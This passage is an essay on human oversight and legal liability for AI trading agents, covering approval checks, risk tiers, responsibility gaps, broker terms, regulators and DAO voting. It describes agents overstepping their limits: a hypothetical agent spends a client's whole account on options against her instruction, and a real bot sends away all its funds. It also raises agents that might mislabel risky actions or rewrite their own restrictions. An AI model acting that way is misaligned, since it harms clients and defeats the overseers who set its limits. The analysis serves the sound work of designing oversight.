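Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents. They rank systems by how much control people give up, from programs in which a model's output has no effect on what happens next to fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code without human constraints. They think the risks to people rise with each level, because an agent that can do more on its own can also cause more kinds of harm when it makes a mistake. They see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify those risks.

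In 1980, American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was false. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

A human check doesn't always improve decisions and can make them worse. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of medical second opinions, describes two trials in which doctors who worked with an AI didn't automatically do better than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who consulted a language model answered questions more accurately than the model alone. However, when the model was wrong, people did better if they also saw arguments for both possible answers, so good design can make the human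 contribution more useful.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 trades, 50 of them bad, and the reviewer makes errors at the same rates as the people who had the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. She would stop 38 of the bad trades but also block about 135 sound ones. By this rough calculation, the check is worthwhile only if a bad trade costs more than about three and a half times as much as a blocked sound one. If the agent improves until only 10 of the 1,000 trades are bad, she would stop about eight of them and block 140 sound ones, and a bad trade would have to cost more than 18 times as much as a blocked sound one.

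Checking a $20 trade would probably not be worth it. But an order that moves someone's retirement savings into a fraudulent fund could easily cost thousands of times as much as delaying a sound order by a day. The reply is therefore a good argument against making people approve everything, but a weak one against human control itself. Besides catching errors, a person may notice that the agent is efficiently pursuing the wrong goal, as Ruth would have if anyone had asked her about the flat.

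Mitchell's group doesn't object to agents that work within human constraints, so its position is compatible with Leila's account as long as the broker enforces the limit and the agent can't change it. The group's position would rule out an agent that could open new accounts, borrow money and rewrite its own restrictions. That seems right, since hardly any client needs such an agent and nobody could predict how much it might lose.

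### Sorting decisions

In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) propose sorting agents into four tiers by risk to decide how much oversight each needs. They would ban agents in the worst tier, such as those that carry out mass surveillance. Agents that manage money are in the high-risk tier and would face audits and continuous monitoring, while personal assistants are in the lowest tier and would need only basic checks. But an assistant such as ChatGPT moves from the lowest tier to the high-risk tier when its user connects it to a brokerage account. Even within that account, selling everything needs more scrutiny than reinvesting a $15 dividend.

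It makes more sense to sort the decisions, by how much harm they could do, whether anyone can undo them, how much time there is, and whether they affect people who never agreed to rely on the agent:

| Decision | Possible harm | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Effect on others | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvest a $15 dividend | Tiny | Yes, cheaply | Days | None | Limits set in advance and occasional sampling |
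| Repay $1,000 of a loan at 3 a.m. to prevent a forced sale | Moderate | Partly | Minutes | Little | The agent acts within a cap and tells the client at once |
| Move $40,000 of retirement savings | Severe | Perhaps not | Days | Perhaps the client's family | The client approves after seeing the consequences |
| Vote to reappoint a company's auditor | Usually small | No | Weeks | Other shareholders | A written policy and regular sampling |
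| Vote on a disputed merger | Large | No | Weeks | Shareholders and employees | A person decides before seeing the model's recommendation |
| Refuse a car loan | Serious for the applicant | Yes, on appeal | Days | The applicant | Regular sampling, and a person who can reverse the refusal |

If the possible harm is small and the client can bear it, the agent can act and someone can check a sample of its actions later. If the harm could be severe and there is time, a person should decide. Sterz and colleagues discuss defences against automation bias, one of which is to form a view before seeing the model's answer, as in the merger vote.

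Urgent decisions are harder. An agent may reasonably take a protective step that people can reverse in the morning. But if a step could do severe and permanent harm and there is no time to ask, a person has to decide beforehand whether to allow it. For most clients, the answer should be no. Leila might allow her agent to sell shares in an emergency but never to borrow money.

Effects on other people call for more oversight even when the client is happy with less, because she can accept risks only for herself.

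The broker's ordinary software should decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval, using fixed rules about amounts and types of action. An agent that sorted its own decisions could label a dangerous one as routine. The rules also have to cover running totals, or an agent that needs approval for any order above $1,000 could move $20,000 without it in forty orders of $500.

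## Who answers when the system causes harm?

Limits and checks will sometimes fail. Suppose Leila's separate account holds $5,000 of shares, and an assistant from an outside developer trades it with the approval step switched off. On Monday she tells the assistant to use options to protect her shares against a market fall this week. She expects it to spend about $100 on put options, which pay out if prices drop. Instead, the assistant sells the shares and puts all $5,000 into options that expire on Friday. Prices rise, and the options expire worthless, leaving the account empty.

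The agent had calculated the order with an options tool, a small program from yet another company. If nobody specifies an amount, the tool defaults to the full value of the account.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | What she meant, but not how the tool chose an amount | The instruction, the approval setting and the size of the account |
| Broker | The holdings and the order, but not the instruction | Which products agents can trade, and which orders go through |
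| Model developer | Perhaps how often the model misreads such instructions, but nothing about this account | The model's training, and its warnings to users |
| Toolmaker | That the tool would spend everything by default, but not what Leila wanted | The default |

Nobody intended the loss, and any of the four could have prevented it. The toolmaker could have done so most easily, by making the tool require an amount. The broker's software could have detected that an account full of ordinary shares was about to hold nothing but four-day options. Leila could have left approvals on, though people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best prompt.

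### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it. The makers and users of machines that learn can't always do that. Some of the harm these machines cause will therefore leave a responsibility gap, meaning that it seems unfair to blame anyone for it.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, the commander couldn't control which target it chose, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

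Leila's loss doesn't fit this pattern very well. Someone at the toolmaker chose a dangerous default, and someone at the broker decided to let agents trade options. If the agent's records include its exchange with the tool, an investigator can find the default in minutes. Without those records, the toolmaker can blame the model and the developer can blame the tool, and the lack of proof will make it look as though nobody is responsible.

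Leila's case would leave a true responsibility gap if the tool had no bad default, the developer had tested the model thoroughly, the broker had sensible limits and her instruction was clear, but the model misread it anyway. It would then be hard to say that anyone did wrong.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that even such cases leave no gap in responsibility, because holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, asking them to explain themselves, or expecting them to put things right, and one can apply without the others. A developer who did nothing wrong can still owe Leila an account of what happened and a correction to the model. This is persuasive about what the developer should do next, but I suspect few people in Leila's position would feel it settled the matter of the $5,000.

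Peter Königs accepted in a 2022 paper that there might be responsibility gaps, where nobody is to blame for a harm, but doubted that they matter much. People already live with harm that is nobody's fault, such as storm damage, and a society can compensate victims without blaming anyone. But an AI agent, unlike a storm, is something a company chooses and profits from. A broker that replaces a human adviser with an agent saves the adviser's salary, and if it also escapes the blame for bad trades, it has a reason to make the switch even when the agent is worse. Königs is right that compensation can solve much of the problem, but only if the company that profits has to contribute.

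### The nearest human

When companies do look for someone to blame, they may pick the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had misunderstood the situation partly because of the misleading panel.

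Leila could easily end up in the same position. She wrote the instruction and turned off the approvals, so someone summarising the incident could truthfully say that she authorised everything, without mentioning the default amount, which she had no way of knowing about. She is partly to blame because she gave a loose instruction to a system that could trade options while she wasn't watching. But she should bear much less than the whole loss if the toolmaker and the broker could have prevented it more easily than she could.

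If a fund manager's AI platform recommends 15,000 votes a year and one analyst approves them, the firm can blame the analyst for a bad vote without admitting that nobody could have checked all 15,000 properly.

### What the brokers' terms do

Under the brokers' terms, Leila bears the loss. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs when they use an agent, and that they assume all risk for its trades. It also warns that an agent may misinterpret instructions and be hard to stop in real time. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* repeats that the company doesn't supervise or audit connected agents.

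Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of five platforms and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Public makes customers solely responsible for checking an agent's instructions before they switch it on. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions. Coinbase has a separate adviser product that is registered as a fiduciary and needs the user's approval before it acts, but the customer still takes full responsibility for the trading.

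Insurance for brokerage accounts won't help Leila either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets go missing, according to Finder. Her broker is solvent, and her assets didn't go missing; the agent spent them.

The warnings describe a real risk. In February, an experimental trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent everything it held, which it reported was worth about $250,000. It had been live for less than three days, and it made the error although its instructions included "make no mistakes". The bot wasn't connected to a brokerage account, but someone who connects a bot to theirs could suffer a similar error.

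These terms have some justification. A broker that merely carries out orders has never had to refund customers for bad ideas, and the customer chooses the outside agent. If Leila had paid a neighbour to place her trades, few people would expect the broker to answer for the neighbour's mistakes. But the broker is more involved with outside agents than it would be with a neighbour, because it built the connection they use, advertises it to millions of customers, decides what the agents can do there, and earns more when they trade.

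The terms also can't remove every duty. The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules. One rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes, and the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million for breaking it. But that rule mainly protects markets and brokers. Leila's order was at a normal price and she had enough money to pay for it, so the broker's controls could have let it through without breaking the rule.

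She can bring a claim against the broker through FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which has a simplified arbitration procedure for claims of up to $50,000. FINRA generally can't order a software developer to take part, so she might have to sue the developer and the toolmaker separately. A lawyer could easily cost more than the $5,000 she lost.

Negligence claims are possible in principle. According to a lawyer interviewed for *AI Agents Can Move Money*, the company that deploys an agent would be liable if a corrupted data feed made it malfunction. The article also notes that users who remove approval requirements may take on more legal risk. Companies try to avoid such claims. The terms of Coinbase's developer toolkit, for example, state that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase".

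### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, members of the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents in brokerage accounts. The copy published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026) lists seven members, all Democrats. The accompanying press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026), lists an eighth, Brittany Pettersen.

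Leila most needs to know whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's ordinary duties, including supervision and acting in the customer's best interest. If those duties still apply in full, she could ask what the broker did to supervise a type of trading it had invited. Otherwise, the disclaimers leave her little recourse against the broker.

The members also asked what liability developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser. Registration as an adviser would make a large difference because advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to extend those duties to developers whether or not they register. The members wanted to know whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, approval procedures and a process for disputes.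 An order-size limit would probably have saved most of Leila's money.

The members asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai reported on 13 August that it had found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026), and none seems to have appeared by early December. The SEC may have answered privately. It was also not legally required to reply, since the letter was a request from members of the minority party, not a subpoena.

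Atkins had already set out a general position in May, when he told an audience of technologists in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime, and said the SEC wouldn't tell firms which models to use. His position on responsibility is clear enough when a broker builds its own agent. But as elmerdata.ai points out, it leaves unclear who deployed an agent when the broker supplied the account, a developer supplied the model and the customer connected the two.

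The broker has a larger role when agents run inside its app. Robinhood chooses which models to offer there and connects them to the account. Even so, Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested a pre-release version, made the tester responsible for every trade and described the output as the outside model's, not Robinhood's. Customers' terms may differ. But under Atkins's principle, a broker would struggle to deny that it had deployed an agent it sells under its own name.

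The registration question is harder. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, ask whether an agent that picks trades gives "investment advice" in the legal sense and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or whoever licenses the tool. They expect the SEC may settle this case by case, with years of litigation. Davis Polk (2026) quotes one of its own securities lawyers, who thinks regulators will increasingly ask which system produced an outcome and who put it on the market. Asking that would at least lead them to Leila's toolmaker, which hardly appears in the present debate.

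Liability can also depend on intent. Suppose the agent had moved the price in its favour by placing large orders and cancelling them seconds later. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal only if someone intended to cancel the orders when placing them. LexBlog notes that it is unclear who holds that intention when an agent generates the orders by its own logic. Leila's contract can make her pay for the agent's losses, but it can't make her criminally liable for an intention she never had. A regulator could more easily penalise the company for failing to supervise its software, if the law required any company to supervise it.

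### FINRA and the voting advisers

FINRA has been more specific than the SEC about what can go wrong. The *GenAI* page of its 2026 oversight report lists several risks of AI agents, at least three of which apply to Leila's case. The agent acted without human approval, went beyond what she had authorised, and lacked the specialised knowledge to see that spending everything on puts is not protection. FINRA also warns that long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace, that agents may leak or misuse sensitive data, and that a badly designed reward can lead an agent to harm investors.

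FINRA's guidance on AI added no new rules. Its position is that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, including Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonable system for supervising its business. In a follow-up article, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, senior FINRA official Ruppert described agents that execute trades as one of six types of agent that member firms were beginning to explore, and stated that the article created no new requirements. The guidance covers how firms use AI, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a customer's own agent.

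The safeguards suggested in FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December, include keeping AI agents out of trading and payment systems, logging their actions in detail, and making clear who has the authority to shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A broker could follow this advice with its own agents while letting 100,000 customers connect theirs to the trading system. That difference seems hard to justify, because customers know less about these risks than the broker's staff do and presumably need at least as much protection.

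Responsibility for share votes is clearer. In a January 2026 speech, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, welcomed the use of AI in proxy voting but said that the adviser still owes the duty to the client. JPMorgan therefore can't answer a complaint about a careless vote by blaming Proxy IQ, because JPMorgan chose the platform, set the voting policy and accepted the job of voting clients' shares. Atkins's principle is easier to apply here because one company holds all the roles that are divided among three in Leila's case.

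A client may struggle to show that a vote did any harm. Suppose an adviser carelessly voted a fund's shares in favour of a merger that would have passed anyway. The adviser may have broken its duty, and a regulator could penalise it for that, but the client has no loss to recover.

### Britain, the EU and Singapore

If Leila lived in London, the Consumer Duty would require her broker to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A named senior manager is responsible for each important part of the firm's business and can be penalized for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Leila could complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. A broker that let agents put a beginner's whole account into four-day options might struggle to defend that decision there, whatever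 its terms said about risk.

Britain hasn't settled who is liable for an AI agent. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, describes a "know your agent" idea from a paper on payments that the regulator's head of innovation co-wrote. Under this approach, a firm would establish who the agent acts for, what it may do, how the user documented that authority, what records exist and who is liable. Carolan expects the liability question to be difficult. The regulator's Mills Review, published in July, discussed how AI agents could steer consumers' financial choices but didn't directly address agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*.

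The EU markets regulator, ESMA, stated in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. That covers the broker's own tools. Finance Magnates considers that neither ESMA nor the AI Act has yet dealt adequately with agentic trading, and the Act's human-oversight rules probably wouldn't cover Leila's agent anyway.

A new EU directive lets people harmed by defective products, including software, claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Leila could claim under the directive if a faulty AI system set fire to her kitchen, but not if it emptied her brokerage account. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law that would have made it easier to prove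 fault in AI cases, but in 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, and to settle in advance which people and suppliers are responsible for what. The framework comes closest to addressing Leila's problem because of this second recommendation, but it gives her no right to compensation. In November 2025, the country's financial regulator proposed guidelines that would make a financial firm's board and senior managers responsible for overseeing its AI, including agents.

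Singapore's courts considered a related question after a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 caused some customers' accounts to buy ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price in bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 sued and won, and the Court of Appeal upheld most of the decision in 2020. Because the software on both sides had no knowledge, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed about such mistakes when writing its program. They could do this because the program followed fixed rules. Apart from the tool's default, nobody wrote the rule that emptied Leila's account, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court would examine. The case also suggests that she would have little chance of getting her money back from whoever sold her the options at the market price.

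### When an AI delegate votes in a DAO

A DAO member whose agent makes a mistake could lose more than she put in. A company's shareholders normally risk only what they paid for their shares, but many DAOs have never registered as companies. American courts have been willing to treat some of them as unincorporated associations or general partnerships, and the members of a general partnership can be personally liable for its debts.

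The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal leveraged trading. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. A federal judge in California accepted this and treated the DAO as an association that could be sued. Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

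The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she saw no proper legal basis for holding people liable for voting and thought it would discourage them from taking part. The court ruled against the DAO as a body, so it didn't order any individual voter to pay.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens argued that the DAO had sold the tokens illegally and that its large backers were partners in it. In November 2024 another federal judge in California let the claims proceed against three investment firms that, according to the complaint, had taken a meaningful part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because the complaint included too little about its involvement. At this early stage the judge assumed the investor's allegations were true, and he didn't decide whether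 anyone had to pay.

No court seems to have considered a case in which a member's AI agent voted on her behalf. The AI has no legal personality, and she authorised it to use her tokens, so a court would probably treat its votes as hers. Saying that she never read the proposals might not help her much, since members who cast their own votes often don't read them either.

If that is right, a personal steward could increase its user's legal risk. Suppose a user holds $500 of tokens and has never voted, so she isn't a member under the CFTC's definition. Then she adopts a steward that votes on 300 proposals a year, one of which approves faulty software that costs outsiders $2 million. The treasury can pay only $500,000. If a court found that the DAO was a general partnership and she was a partner, the victims could in principle pursue her for the remaining $1.5 million, and she would have to seek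 contributions from other members, many of them anonymous. They would more likely pursue rich investors, as Samuels did, but a small holder shouldn't have to rely on that.

Liability is uncertain in a different way when a member assigns tokens to an outside AI delegate. The member has authorised someone else to decide, and the delegate's operator may look like the more active participant. A court could hold either or both liable.

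A DAO can reduce this risk by adopting a legal form. Since July 2024, Wyoming has let DAOs register as a type of non-profit association whose members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. A member considering using a steward should probably find out whether her DAO has adopted a form like this before she worries about which model the steward runs on.

### Making someone pay

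Under a fault-based rule, Leila gets compensation only if she can show that somebody was careless and that this caused her loss. The rule is fair to careful companies but hard on her, because the evidence is in company records and an opaque model may leave no proof of why it acted.

When victims struggle to prove fault, companies also have less incentive to take care. Suppose a broker could spend $150,000 a year on a check that prevents 100 losses of $5,000, or $500,000 in total. If only one victim in five manages to prove fault, the broker expects to pay $100,000 in compensation without the check, so it saves money by leaving the check out. Under strict liability, which requires a company to pay for certain harm even if it wasn't careless, the broker would owe the full $500,000 and would add the check.

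Strict liability should not cover all trading losses, because a customer could then tell an agent to make a wild bet, keep the winnings if it paid off and demand a refund if it didn't. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) describes a person who had ChatGPT manage a portfolio of very small companies. The portfolio beat the main American share index by nearly 30% at first, but later fell about 35% behind. Nobody had misread anything, so there is no good reason for anyone else to make up the shortfall.

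The rule should therefore cover losses caused by departures from the instruction, while the customer bears losses caused by bad luck. An arbitrator could ask what a sensible person would have understood Leila to mean, as courts do with contracts. Nobody who wants to protect shares expects the agent to sell them all, so she should win. A customer who typed "do whatever you think is best" should usually lose. Many cases will fall in between, but an arbitrator can decide them from the instruction and the orders without knowing how the model works, which makes this test much more practical than a search for fault.

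Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available for compensation even if the toolmaker is two people with no savings. Robinhood has reported about 200,000 agentic accounts, according to Finder. If one account in 1,000 lost $1,700 to a misread instruction each year, the total would be $340,000, or $1.70 per account before the insurer's costs. But agents running on the same model can fail together. If a bad update made 20,000 agents misread instructions on one night, the losses would be $34 million, 100 times that annual total. An insurer would have to hold reserves for such an event, so it would charge a higher premium and might cap its payouts.

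Under Britain's law on self-driving cars, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This is useful because the victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed.

A similar rule for brokerage accounts would make the broker refund Leila and then try to recover the money from the toolmaker or the developer. The broker is the easiest party for her to find, regulators already license it, and it can limit which agents connect and how large their orders are. If it had to pay first, it would have a strong reason to ask toolmakers about their default settings.

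The main objection is that brokers would respond by accepting only a few approved agents and charging for access. Schwab's pilot, with its single model, already looks something like this. Small developers would lose business, and some customers would lose a tool that had never harmed them. Limiting the refund to, say, the first $10,000 of each loss would reduce the problem while fully protecting most people with accounts like Leila's. Customers could still connect an unapproved agent at their own risk, provided the broker makes them choose this explicitly and doesn't put it in the terms for everyone.

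Making each DAO voter pay first would put the loss on people who may hold $200 of tokens and can't control the software any better than the victims can. A fairer rule would make the treasury pay, require DAOs that handle outsiders' money to carry insurance, and reserve personal liability for those with real control, such as a dominant investor or the operator of a delegate that decides most votes.
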